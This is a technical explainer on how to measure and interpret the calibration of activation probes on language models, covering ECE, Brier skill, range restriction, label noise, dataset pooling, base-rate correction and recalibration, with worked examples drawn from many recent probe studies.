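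Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, measure miscalibration without bins. They sort the cases by prediction, calculate label minus prediction for each one, multiply each difference by the next, and average the products. In a calibrated region the differences are independent chance errors, so the products average zero. Neighbouring cases have nearly the same prediction, so in a miscalibrated region their differences are shifted in the same direction on average, which makes the average product positive. Among the extreme probe's 0.01 predictions, for example, the differences average 0.49 and the products about 0.24. Over both groups the products average 0.124, the same as the miscalibration part of the Brier score. Chatterjee and Barber prove that the measure never overestimates this part on average, and that it underestimates it by very little unless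 the miscalibration jumps up and down many times along the scale.

They also explain why every method needs some assumption of that kind. Suppose a probe's predictions are all very close to 0.5 but never identical. The outcomes could be coin flips, in which case the probe is almost perfectly calibrated. Or each outcome could be determined by, say, the tenth decimal place of the prediction, in which case every prediction is off by about 0.5. Each value occurs only once, so the two situations look the same however much test data there is. Any estimate of the squared calibration error must therefore be wrong by at least 0.125 in one of them. Measurement isn't hopeless, because real probes are unlikely to behave as in the second situation, but ECE can't be measured without assumptions.

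### Why compressed predictions can pass as calibrated

The main difficulty with ECE for probes is that a probe can get a low ECE without any information about the label, and a better estimate of ECE doesn't solve this. A probe that always predicts the base rate has an ECE of 0. Kissling and colleagues point out that ACE is also 0 for a classifier that guesses at random between two options and always states a confidence of 50%, so they report the Brier score as well.

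Kissling and colleagues count predictions as well calibrated if their ACE is below 0.1. Probes B and C would both pass with an ACE of 0.064, although B's predictions are too extreme and C's vary only a third as much as they should.

The less a probe's predictions correlate with the success rates, the easier it is for the probe to get a low ECE. If the correlation were 0.3 instead of 0.6, calibrated predictions would have an SD of only 0.06. A probe that compressed them to a third of that spread, an SD of 0.02, would have a true ECE of 0.03. So when a probe's AUROC is near 0.5, an ECE of 0.03 shows little more than that its average prediction is close to the base rate.

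### A Brier score without a base rate

*What Am I Missing?* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2026) uses a probe to decide when a language model should get help with a mathematics problem. A "student" model pauses in the middle of its solution and writes a question for a "teacher" model, usually another copy of itself. The probe is a small neural network that uses the student's activations from before and after it wrote the question to predict how often the student will reach the correct answer. If the lowest prediction over several candidate questions is 0.6 or less, the teacher answers one of them and the student rewrites the step.

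Luo and colleagues call the probe reasonably calibrated and cite Brier scores from 0.157 for the language model Qwen3-1.7B to 0.121 for the larger Qwen3-14B. They add that calibration improves linearly with model size. But Brier scores can't support either claim unless they are compared with the score of a constant prediction on the same cases.

For yes/no labels, always predicting the base rate would match the probe's Brier score of 0.121 if the student were right 86% of the time. Qwen3-14B solved 88.5% of the problems in one test set without help, and at that rate the constant prediction would score 0.102, which is better than the probe. But about half of the cases in the probe's own validation data were wrong, so the constant would score about 0.25 there, and 0.121 would be a good score. A score of 0.121 could therefore come from a useful probe or from one that does worse than the constant.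 The improvement with model size is just as ambiguous, because larger models are right more often and the constant's score falls as accuracy rises above 50%.

If the labels are success rates over several attempts, as Luo and colleagues' description suggests, the constant is even harder to beat, because its score is the variance of those rates. That variance is lower than *ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*) unless every rate is 0 or 1. A table of validation results uses *ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*) as the variance, so if the labels are success rates, it would overstate the share of variance that the probe explains, given as 55% for Qwen3-14B.

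The appendix has more statistics, but its Brier scores are higher than those in the main text, perhaps because they come from a different set of cases:

| Language model | Cases | Spearman's ρ with success rate or correctness | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1,562 | 0.21–0.25 | 0.197 | 0.103 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,767 | 0.24–0.27 | 0.209 | 0.157 |
| Qwen3-14B | 857 | 0.33–0.36 | 0.195 | 0.154 |
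| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 532 | 0.20–0.21 | 0.177 | 0.109 |

ECE, which measures calibration, is worse for the two larger Qwen models than for the smallest, although rank correlation improves with size. The predictions are off by 10 to 16 percentage points on average. With ten bins and independent cases, sampling error alone would give an ECE of only about 0.03 to 0.05, so most of this error is real miscalibration. All four ECE values also fail the 0.1 standard of Kissling and colleagues.

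The table doesn't include the base rate, but we can still use it to roughly compare the probe with a constant prediction of the base rate. Miscalibration is at least the square of ECE, because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. For Qwen3-14B, this gives a minimum of 0.154² = 0.024. Resolution is roughly the squared correlation times the variance of the labels, which can't exceed 0.25. With a correlation of 0.33 to 0.36, resolution is at most about 0.03. The two nearly cancel, so the probe is probably not much better than the constant, and may be worse. The same calculation favours the constant for Qwen3-4B and gives a near tie for the other two models. It is approximate because it treats Spearman's ρ as Pearson's *r*.

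The probe can still be useful for deciding when to ask for help. Luo and colleagues chose the cut-off of 0.6 by trying several values on training data, which partly compensates for predictions that are too high or too low. The decision then depends mainly on the ranking of the predictions, and the correlations, though weak, are clearly above zero. But a prediction of 0.6 shouldn't be taken to mean a 60% chance of a correct answer.

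*Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) gives enough information to interpret its Brier scores. Its probe predicts whether an irrelevant detail in a physics problem, such as the floor area of the laboratory, will lower a language model's confidence in the correct answer. The test data are 135 groups of near-identical problems, 70 of them positive, so a constant prediction of 70/135 scores 70/135 × 65/135 = 0.250. The probe scores 0.204, a skill of 0.18. A simpler classifier based on the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the model's next-token probabilities scores 0.214, a skill of 0.14.

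Mishra and colleagues conclude that the probe matches this simpler classifier while adding calibrated probabilities, but they also report that the simpler classifier has the lower ECE. The probe's small lead in the Brier score therefore probably comes from better resolution, not better calibration. With only 135 groups and ten bins, even a calibrated probe would have an ECE of about 0.1, so there is too little data to tell which is better calibrated.

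## Why does the same probe score differently on another test set?

Probe A's correlation with the success rates is 0.60 on the 1,000 invented questions. On other test sets, the same probe with the same weights could have a correlation of 0.35 or 0.75, and its slope of labels on predictions could be 0.34 or 1.55. Such changes don't have to mean that the activations have become more or less informative. They can come entirely from the choice of test cases or from the way someone measured the labels. (Transfer to data where the relation between activations and labels is itself different is a separate problem.)

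### Choosing cases by their label

Suppose a researcher builds a test set with fewer very easy and very hard questions, so that the SD of the success rates falls from 0.20 to 0.10 while their mean stays at 0.50. This doesn't change what probe A predicts for questions with a given success rate. For questions with a rate of 0.70 it still predicts 0.57 on average, and its predictions still scatter around that average with an SD of 0.12 × √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.096. The regression of predictions on labels therefore keeps its slope of 0.36, and the other figures follow from it:

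covariance = 0.36 × 0.10² = 0.0036

variance of predictions = 0.36² × 0.10² + 0.096² = 0.0105

*r* = 0.0036 / (0.10 × √0.0105) = 0.35

slope of labels on predictions = 0.0036 / 0.0105 = 0.34

The same calculation works for a test set with more extreme questions. If the success rates are normally distributed, keeping only the easiest 19% and hardest 19% of questions raises the SD to about 0.30.

| Test questions | SD of labels | SD of predictions | *r* | Slope of labels on predictions | R² |
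|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Mostly medium success rates | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.34 | −0.33 |
| Mostly extreme success rates | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.49 |
| Mostly medium predictions | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

Probe A's predictions look much too extreme on the medium questions, where they do worse than always predicting the mean. On the extreme questions, the slope of 1.55 makes them look too close to the mean. The probe is calibrated on the full set of questions, so stretching its predictions by a factor of 1.55 would make them too extreme for that set. But if the probe will be used mostly on very easy or very hard questions, its predictions really are too close to the mean and should be stretched.

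The last row shows selection on the prediction instead of the label, which happens, for example, if reviewers only label answers the probe was unsure about. The average success rate at each prediction stays the same, so the slope of labels on predictions remains 1. The correlation still falls to 0.35, because the predictions vary less but the labels scatter around them as much as before.

### Range restriction

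Psychologists call the loss of correlation in a narrowed sample range restriction. It is a familiar problem in personnel selection, where employers hire only the applicants who did well on a test and can't observe how the others would have performed. *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance* (Dunbar and Linn, 1991) illustrates it with 5,000 simulated people whose test scores and job performance had a correlation of 0.60. Keeping the half with the higher test scores reduced the correlation to 0.398, and keeping the half with the better performance reduced it to 0.412. Selecting on test scores did not change the regression line of performance on test scores, but selecting on performance made it flatter.

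Selection can reverse a comparison between two predictors. In another of Dunbar and Linn's examples, one test correlates 0.50 with performance and a second correlates 0.45. If an employer hires the top half on the first test, the correlations among those hired are 0.33 and 0.35, so the worse test looks slightly better. The same could happen to probes. If people use an old probe to choose which answers to check, and a researcher then compares it with a new probe on those answers, the comparison favours the new one.

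A correction is available if you know the SD of the selection variable before and after selection. R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range. (Thorndike Case 2)*, a help page for the statistics language R, gives it as

*R* = (*rS*/*s*) / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*S*²/*s*²)

where *r* and *s* are the correlation and SD in the selected sample, and *R* and *S* are those in the full population. For probe A on the medium questions, *r* is 0.35 and *S*/*s* is 2, which gives back 0.60. For the extreme questions, *S*/*s* is 2/3, and the result is again 0.60.

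The formula assumes that the relation is a straight line with constant scatter, and that selection used only the variable whose standard deviations you enter. Dunbar and Linn tested the selection assumption by selecting on a third variable, which had a correlation of 0.90 with the test scores, and then correcting as if they had selected on the test scores themselves. The corrected correlation was 0.540 instead of 0.60. They expect such undercorrection to be common in practice, because researchers rarely know exactly how the selection happened.

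### Contrastive test sets

Probe researchers more often widen the range than narrow it, because they test on clear positives and clear negatives and leave out ambiguous cases, which are hard to label. In *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach*, Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005) examined the same practice in psychology, where some researchers study only people with very high or very low scores. Using only extreme cases makes a relation easier to detect with a fixed number of cases, which saves money when labels are expensive. But it also inflates the correlation, most of all when the true correlation is moderate. Preacher and colleagues repeat an older warning that such a sample can show whether a linear relation exists but not how strong it is.

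AUROC also depends on which questions are in the test set. Suppose the label is whether a question's true success rate is above 0.50, and scores and success rates are normally distributed. Probe A's AUROC is then 0.78 on all questions, but rises to about 0.90 if we keep only the easiest and hardest quarters.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* tests its probes on data without ambiguous cases. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each conversation from 1 to 10, and the researchers removed conversations with ratings from 4 to 7 and those where GPT-4o's confidence in its rating was below 8 out of 10. This makes the labels more reliable, but it means the AUROCs measure how well the probes separate obvious cases. They would probably be lower on an unfiltered stream of conversations.

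### Noise in the labels

When researchers estimate a success rate *q* from *K* attempts, the share correct has a sampling variance of *q*(1 − *q*)/*K*. In the invented example, *q*(1 − *q*) averages 0.21, so using five attempts adds 0.21/5 = 0.042 to the variance of the true success rates, which is 0.04.

This noise leaves the slope of labels on predictions at 1, because it is unrelated to the predictions. The correlation falls because its denominator contains the SD of the measured labels:

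measured *r* = true *r* × SD(true labels) / SD(measured labels)

A perfect probe has a true *r* of 1, so the ratio of the two SDs is the highest correlation we can expect from any probe with these labels.

| Attempts per question | SD of measured labels | Highest possible *r* | Probe A's *r* | Probe A's slope of labels on predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 1 |
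| 16 | 0.23 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 1 |

A correlation of 0.42 with five attempts per question is therefore as good as 0.57 with 50. You can estimate the noise variance by averaging share correct × share wrong / (*K* − 1) over all questions. For probe A's test set with five attempts, this would be about 0.042. Subtracting it from the measured variance of 0.082 leaves a true variance of 0.04, so the highest possible *r* is √(0.04/0.082) = 0.70. Dividing the measured *r* by this gives 0.42/0.70 = 0.60.

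This doesn't work with one attempt per question, because you can't tell from a single outcome how much repeated attempts would vary. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues list their use of a single sampled answer as a limitation because it ignores the randomness in the model's answers.

Changes in the labels may also explain part of a result by Lugoloobi and colleagues. They ran GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium and high reasoning effort, with five attempts per problem, and trained a probe for each level. Spearman's ρ between predictions and success rates fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.50 at medium and 0.40 at high. They conclude that extended reasoning makes the model's success harder to predict from its activations. But reasoning also makes the model more accurate. On a related set of mathematics benchmarks, the share of problems it solved by majority vote rose from 87% to 92%. With more success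 rates close to 1, the probe has less variation to predict.

The baselines support this explanation. The ρ of a model that used only the words in each problem fell from 0.42 to 0.25, and the ρ of problem length alone fell from 0.30 to 0.19. These are drops of about 40%, compared with about 30% for the probe, even though neither baseline uses activations and the problems were the same at every level of effort. Much of the probe's decline therefore probably comes from success rates becoming harder to predict by any method. Reporting the SD of the success rates at each level, with the noise removed, would help settle the question.

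Wrong labels are a different problem from noisy success rates. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) derives their average effect on AUROC for a test set with equally many positives and negatives. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong at random, AUROC shifts by about

*e* × |2 × AUROC − 1|

If 5% of the labels are wrong, an AUROC of 0.90 would fall to 0.86. A calibrated probe would also look slightly overconfident. Where it predicts 0.90, the observed share of positives would be 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86, and where it predicts 0.10, the share would be 0.14. The slope of labels on predictions would fall from 1 to 0.90.

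### Pooling several datasets

Many studies combine test cases from several sources and calculate one figure for all of them. Suppose two equally large datasets have average success rates of 0.3 and 0.7, with an SD of 0.1 within each. A probe identifies which dataset a question comes from and predicts that dataset's average. The variance is 0.04 for the predictions and 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05 for the labels, so *r* = √(0.04/0.05) = 0.89. The slope of labels on predictions is 1, and the probe is perfectly calibrated. But it gives every question within a dataset the same prediction, so it can't rank them. If each label were the outcome of a single attempt, the probe's AUROC would be 0.70 on the pooled data and 0.50 on each dataset.

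*HalluPrism* (2026) reports an extreme real case. It predicts which kind of error, if any, a model will make on questions about images. Its benchmarks concentrate on different errors, such as seeing objects that aren't there or confusing spatial relations. Just knowing which benchmark a question came from gives an AUROC of 0.976. Adding the identity of the model and measurements of how it reacts to altered inputs raises this only to 0.991. The improvement is easier to see in the F1 score averaged over the kinds of error, which rises from 0.558 to 0.783. (F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are truly positive with the share of positives that get flagged.)

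The effect is smaller but still important in *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026), which trains a probe to detect responses containing claims not supported by their source documents. The probe uses the activations of a separate language model that reads the finished response. The 2,700 test responses come from six language models, and the share with unsupported claims ranges from 9.3% for GPT-4 to 55.8% for Mistral-7B. AUROC is 0.894 on the pooled responses but averages 0.857 when calculated separately for each of the six models. Many pairs in the pooled data consist of an unsupported response from a weak model and a supported one from a strong model, so the probe can order them correctly by detecting differences between the models.

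The choice of test set can change which method seems best. An earlier detector, LUMINA, reached 0.857 on responses from GPT-4 and ChatGPT. The probe averages 0.818 on those two models, although its pooled score is 0.894. Rathmayr and colleagues make this comparison themselves and don't claim to be more accurate than LUMINA. They claim a different advantage, that their probe needs no access to the activations of the model that wrote the response.

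Pooling can also lower AUROC. In cross-validation, a separately trained model scores each part of the data, and one model's scores may be higher overall than another's. Pooling then compares positive cases scored by one model with negative cases scored by another. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), one method for detecting false statements has an average AUROC of 0.731 over the separate parts of one dataset, but 0.688 on the pooled scores. It ranks first on that dataset by the average, but another method beats it on the pooled scores.

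The simplest remedy is to report each dataset's score along with the average. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) separates the data further. It calculates AUROC within each problem, over several sampled answers, and then averages over the problems that have both correct and wrong answers. This measures how well a score separates correct from wrong answers to the same problem. It would be unsuitable for a probe that reads only the question, because such a probe gives every answer to a problem the same score. Its AUROC would be 0.50 even if it predicted every problem's success rate perfectly.

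Researchers can also remove the influence of a known variable. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) uses regression to subtract the parts of a probe's log-odds explained by problem source, difficulty and length, then calculates AUROC from the remainder. Rathmayr and colleagues instead compared only responses of similar length, which reduced their AUROC from 0.894 to 0.881, so length explains little of their result. Subtracting difficulty is more questionable. It helps test whether the probe detects anything else, but it removes the information an operator needs to send hard questions to a better model.

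### Opposite errors that cancel

A probe can also look better calibrated on pooled data than it is on any of the datasets in the pool. If a probe predicted 0.5 for every question in the two datasets above, its predictions would be 0.2 too high on one dataset and 0.2 too low on the other, but the reliability diagram for the pooled data would show a single point on the diagonal.

Here the datasets are known, so anyone can draw a diagram for each. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, look for such groups when they aren't known in advance. They first generated 10,000 artificial cases in three clusters. The true log-odds equal the predicted log-odds in the first cluster, are 1 higher in the second, and are 1 lower in the third. At a prediction of 0.50, the true probabilities are therefore 0.50, 0.73 and 0.27. These average 0.50, and the overall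 diagram lies close to the diagonal.

The method trains a small neural network to place cases on a map where neighbours have similar errors (label minus prediction). It estimates the error of a new case by averaging the errors of neighbouring training cases. A penalty keeps neighbourhoods from becoming so small that the average only reproduces the chance error of one or two cases. On the three clusters, the estimated errors had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ones, although the method was not told which cluster each case belonged to.

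Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then applied the method to the predictions of 12 language models on four benchmarks. These predictions were the models' own probabilities rather than a probe's, but the same cancelling can happen with either. For each model and benchmark, they used the map to find one region where predictions seemed too high and one where they seemed too low, and measured the calibration error in each on test data. In 18 of the 48 combinations, the error in the worse region was at least 0.06 larger than the overall error. That region contained 41% of the test cases on average.

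Recalibration based only on the prediction can't fix this, because two cases with a prediction of 0.50 get the same corrected value even if one prediction is too high and the other too low. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tried isotonic regression and temperature scaling, which multiplies all log-odds by the same number. Both improved calibration overall but often made it worse for cases that had been well calibrated. Adjusting each prediction by the estimated error in its neighbourhood reduced the error in both miscalibrated regions.

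A probe can be calibrated overall even if its predictions are too high in some regions of the inputs and too low in others, but it then fails to use a pattern that could improve its predictions. Its calibration also depends on the mix of cases, so it may not hold on another test set. On a test set drawn only from the cluster with the higher log-odds, 73% of the cases with a prediction of 0.50 would be positive.

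### When the base rate changes

Researchers often train and test probes on equally many positive and negative cases, even when positives are rare in practice. Suppose a probe trained on such balanced data is calibrated there and predicts 0.90 for a case. In use, only 1% of cases are positive. If the scores within each class are distributed as before, Bayes' rule gives the corrected odds:

new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

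where π is the share of positive cases. A probability of 0.90 means odds of 9, and the balanced training data have class odds of 1. The new odds are 9 × (0.01/0.99) = 0.091, which is a probability of 0.091/1.091 = 0.083. A case that seemed almost certain to be positive is therefore negative more than nine times out of ten.

For a logistic probe, the correction just adds a constant, here ln(0.01/0.99) = −4.6, to every raw score. This requires estimating the new base rate but not retraining the probe.

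AUROC doesn't depend on how common positive cases are, but Pearson's *r* does, because a 0/1 label varies less when positives are rare. If a probe's scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both classes and its AUROC is 0.84, the correlation between score and label is 0.58 on balanced data and 0.14 when 1% of cases are positive.

A probe in *VERS* (2026) has this AUROC of 0.84 and an even lower base rate. At each paragraph break in a model's reasoning, it predicts whether a productive episode of doubt is about to start. This was true of only 769 of 150,501 breaks, about 0.5%. The probe triggers an intervention at the 10% of breaks with the highest scores, so even if it caught every productive episode, at most about 5% of interventions would come just before one. *VERS* didn't measure this share directly. If the scores for the two kinds of break were normally distributed with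 equal spread, the probe would catch about 55% of the productive episodes, and about 3% of interventions would come just before one. On a balanced test set, about 85% of the breaks above the same cut-off would come just before a productive episode.

The base rate also matters for the probe that Rathmayr and colleagues trained. They used class weights that give supported and unsupported responses equal total influence, which has much the same effect as balancing the data. If the scores within each class are distributed the same way in every test set, a prediction of 0.50 corresponds to an actual probability equal to the base rate. That is about 35% for the pooled test responses, but only about 10% for those from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. With a fixed cut-off of 0.50, F1 is 0.763 on the pooled data and about 0.40 for each of those two models. Predictions that are too high don't account for all of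 this drop, because F1 usually falls when positives become rarer, even with a well-chosen cut-off. Rathmayr and colleagues advise anyone with a different base rate to set their own cut-off.

The correction fails if the scores within each class change along with the base rate. The test sets in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* are balanced and leave out ambiguous conversations. Probabilities fitted on these sets, then corrected for the true share of high-stakes conversations, would probably underestimate false alarms, because the ambiguous low-stakes conversations in real use are likely to score higher than the obvious ones in the test sets. Avoiding this requires a labelled random sample of conversations from real use, including the ambiguous ones.

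## What have studies of language-model probes found, and does recalibration help?

The base-rate correction is a simple form of recalibration that adds the same constant to every raw score. Recalibration converts a probe's scores into better probabilities without changing the probe. Researchers usually fit the conversion to held-out labelled cases by temperature scaling, Platt scaling or isotonic regression.

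### How the methods work

Temperature scaling divides every raw score *s* by the same positive number *T* before applying the sigmoid:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*/*T*))

Temperature scaling uses the *T* that gives the lowest log loss on the calibration data. A *T* above 1 moves predictions towards 0.50, and a *T* below 1 moves them away. A score of 0 stays at 0.50 whatever *T* is, so the method can't properly correct predictions that are too high or too low overall.

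The extreme probe from the earlier example shows this. It predicted 0.99 for questions that the model answered correctly 90% of the time, and 0.01 for questions that it answered correctly 50% of the time. The best *T* is 5.4, which changes the predictions to 0.70 and 0.30. Both are 0.20 too low, and the Brier score is 0.210, the same as for always predicting 0.70.

Platt scaling also adds a constant. It uses the intercept *a* and slope *b* from the logistic regression of outcomes on the probe's log-odds:

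*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* + *bs*)))

For the extreme probe these were 1.10 and 0.24, which give exactly 0.90 and 0.50. Two numbers can always fit two groups, but they may fit a real probe's many different scores poorly.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the share of positives never falls as the score rises. Suppose eight calibration cases, sorted from the lowest score to the highest, have the labels 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1. Wherever a label or average is higher than the next one, the method merges the cases involved and gives them all the average of their labels. It repeats this until no value is higher than the next. Here the second, third and fourth cases merge into a step at 1/3 and the next three into a step at 2/3, which gives 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 1. A new case gets the fitted value for its score.

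Temperature scaling never changes the ranking of cases. Platt scaling keeps the ranking if *b* is positive but reverses it if *b* is negative, which can happen if the scores rank the calibration cases worse than chance. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two cases, but it gives all cases on the same step the same prediction, so AUROC can change slightly.

Platt scaling and isotonic regression also need different amounts of data. With *n* calibration cases, the standard error of Platt's constant *a* is at least 2/√*n*. For 100 cases that is 0.2 in log-odds, or about 0.05 in probability near the middle of the scale. An isotonic step near 0.50 needs 100 cases of its own to be equally precise, and with ten cases its standard error is 0.16. In the example with eight cases, the predictions of 0 and 1 each depend on a single label. If a prediction of 0 or 1 is wrong for even one new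 case, the log loss is infinite.

### Medical answers in four styles

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to recognise wrong medical answers. (This is a different team from the Mishra and colleagues who studied physics problems.) They paired each of 500 medical exam questions from the MedQA collection with its correct answer and a wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every pair in four registers, or styles of writing: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, clinical notes and colloquial internet language.

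They asked four language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters whether each answer was medically correct, and fitted logistic probes to the activations at the last token of that prompt. They trained the probes on the textbook versions of 400 questions (800 cases) and tested them on the other 100 questions in all four registers (200 cases per register).

The probes ranked answers fairly well. On textbook answers, AUROC ranged from 0.733 for Gemma-2-2B (95% interval 0.67 to 0.79) to 0.802 for Llama-3-8B (0.74 to 0.86). In the other registers, it was 0.095 lower on average.

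The probabilities were much worse. Across the 16 combinations of model and register, ECE was between 0.194 and 0.395. Always predicting 0.50 would have given an ECE of 0, because exactly half of the answers were correct.

To test recalibration, Mishra and colleagues divided the 100 test questions in half. They fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression on one half and measured ECE on the other, which has only 100 cases per register. These are the averages over the four models:

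| Register | Raw ECE | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Patient | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
| Clinical note | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
| Colloquial | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |
| Mean | 0.341 | 0.135 | 0.234 |

Mishra and colleagues point out that 15 of the 16 combinations still have an ECE above 0.05 after Platt scaling, and conclude that recalibration is necessary but not sufficient. The test is too small to support that conclusion. With 100 cases and ten bins, even perfectly calibrated predictions would have a measured ECE of roughly 0.09 to 0.12, depending on how many of the bins contain predictions. The Platt-scaled textbook predictions may therefore be close to perfectly calibrated. The patient and colloquial ones probably still have some real calibration error, though much less than before scaling.

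They suggest that isotonic regression did worse than Platt scaling because it overfitted, which is plausible with 100 calibration cases. But overfitting should have hurt it about equally in every register, and it nearly matched Platt scaling on textbook answers. The gap in the other registers would make more sense if they had fitted both maps on textbook answers and then applied them to the other registers. The lowest and highest steps of the isotonic map may have been near 0 and 1, which would produce many extreme predictions in any register with many extreme scores. This is conjecture, because they don't say clearly whether they refitted the maps for each register.

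Neither method can fix a wrong ranking. For a question about p-values, Llama-3-8B's probe gave the wrong answer a probability of 1.000 and the correct answer 0.003. Platt scaling changed these to 0.795 and 0.249, so the wrong answer still has a much higher probability than the correct one.

### Why the best cut-off moved from 0.04 to 1.00

Mishra and colleagues also looked for the best cut-off in each register, defined as the one that maximises the share of correct answers above it minus the share of wrong answers above it. For Llama-3-8B it varied over almost the whole scale:

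| Register | AUROC | Best cut-off | Accuracy at 0.50 | Accuracy at best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.808 | 0.64 | 74.0% | 76.5% |
| Patient | 0.730 | 0.97 | 64.5% | 67.5% |
| Clinical note | 0.681 | 1.00 | 59.5% | 65.0% |
| Colloquial | 0.699 | 0.04 | 63.0% | 68.0% |

Moving the cut-off a long way raised accuracy by at most 5.5 percentage points, even though they had the advantage of choosing each cut-off on the same 200 cases they used to measure accuracy. When most predictions are close to 0 or 1, few cases lie in between, so even a large move reclassifies few answers. They also used the best layer for each register, so the four rows may describe different probes.

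The problem was worse for some other models. On clinical notes, Gemma-3-4B's probe classified 53.5% of answers correctly at a cut-off of 0.50, barely better than chance, and its F1 was only 0.191. With the best cut-off, accuracy rose to 61.5% and F1 to 0.605. At 0.50 the probe had evidently labelled nearly every answer as incorrect, although its scores did rank correct answers above incorrect ones to some extent.

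This resembles probe D, whose predictions are all shifted by the same amount. A change of register seems to move all the scores up or down, so adding a separate constant for each register should remove much of the error. In this dataset you could choose these constants without labels. Half of the answers in every register are correct, so the median score is a natural cut-off. In practice nobody knows the share of correct answers in advance, and estimating it requires labelled cases.

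### Forecasts and stated confidence

Sarfati and colleagues got much better probabilities from their probes without recalibration. Their forecasting model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, answers questions about future events and gives a confidence level with each answer. They tested a probe on 3,020 answers, ten for each of 302 questions. They repeated the comparison with two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, training each probe on 11,835 answers and testing it on 2,960.

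| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated confidence | ECE, probe | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

For the two GLM models, the probe seems to improve both ranking and calibration. But part of the gain in ranking could come from leaks, because the probe uses activations from the model's written reasoning, where GLM-4.7-Flash often drafts its answer. After Sarfati and colleagues removed the answers with this problem and those without a usable stated confidence, only 423 were left. On these, the probe's AUROC was 0.055 higher (95% interval −0.006 to 0.111). So the probe may still rank better for this model, but only the gain in calibration is well supported.

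For GLM-4.5-Air, the analysis excluded answers where the model had already stated a probability in its reasoning. On the remaining 1,747 answers, the probe's AUROC was 0.110 higher (interval 0.069 to 0.149), so here it also improved the ranking.

The best probes may be as well calibrated as this test can measure. If the 3,020 answers were independent, a perfectly calibrated probe would have an ECE of about 0.02. But the ten answers to each question tend to be right or wrong together. If they always were, there would effectively be only 302 cases, and the ECE would be about 0.06. An ECE of 0.044 or 0.054 could therefore come from a perfectly calibrated probe.

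The choice of probe could also make the result for Eternis-Forecaster look slightly too good. Sarfati and colleagues say they chose the probe because it scored best in a comparison of layers, positions and types of pooling, but they calculated those scores on the test questions. For the GLM models, they chose the probes on separate validation data.

Eternis-Forecaster's stated confidence has a reported Brier score of 0.190. In a related test the model answered 37% of questions correctly, and at that rate always predicting 37% would score 0.233. The stated confidence therefore has a skill of about 0.18, even though it is too high for many forecasts.

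The probe stayed better calibrated than stated confidence on questions from other sources, but its error varied. On sports questions, its ECE was 0.064, compared with 0.089 for stated confidence. On questions based on Al Jazeera articles, its ECE was 0.140, compared with 0.178.

### Is the comparison with stated confidence fair?

A probe is trained on thousands of labelled answers that a model's stated confidence doesn't use. If the probe is better calibrated, the improvement could come from those labels rather than from extra information in the activations. A fair comparison uses the same labels to recalibrate the stated confidence.

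Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, compared a linear probe with two recalibrated measures of a model's confidence. They used three language models and seven datasets of factual, mathematical and exam questions. Before each model answered a question, they asked how confident it was that it could answer. They also measured P(True), the probability that the model gives to "Yes" rather than "No" when asked whether it can answer correctly. They recalibrated both measures by isotonic regression on the training data.

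Their labels are success rates estimated from 100 attempts per question. The Brier scores are therefore squared errors against success rates and contain almost none of the chance error that single attempts add. Averaged over the seven datasets, they are:

| Model | Stated confidence | Stated, recalibrated | P(True) | P(True), recalibrated | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.184 | 0.098 | 0.150 | 0.099 | 0.073 |
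| Qwen3-8B | 0.238 | 0.099 | 0.294 | 0.087 | 0.078 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.085 | 0.053 | 0.194 | 0.072 | 0.073 |

Recalibration removes 87% of the probe's advantage over stated confidence for Qwen3-8B and 78% for Olmo-3-7B. After recalibration, stated confidence is clearly better than the probe for gpt-oss-20b. The probe beats both alternatives in 16 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset before recalibration and in 12 afterwards. It remains the best method for Olmo-3-7B on every dataset, so that model's activations seem to contain information missing from its answers about itself.

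Yang and colleagues also compare each method with random guessing, where every prediction is a random number between 0 and 1. This is a very weak standard. If a question has a success rate of μ, the expected squared error of a random guess is

(0.5 − μ)² + 1/12

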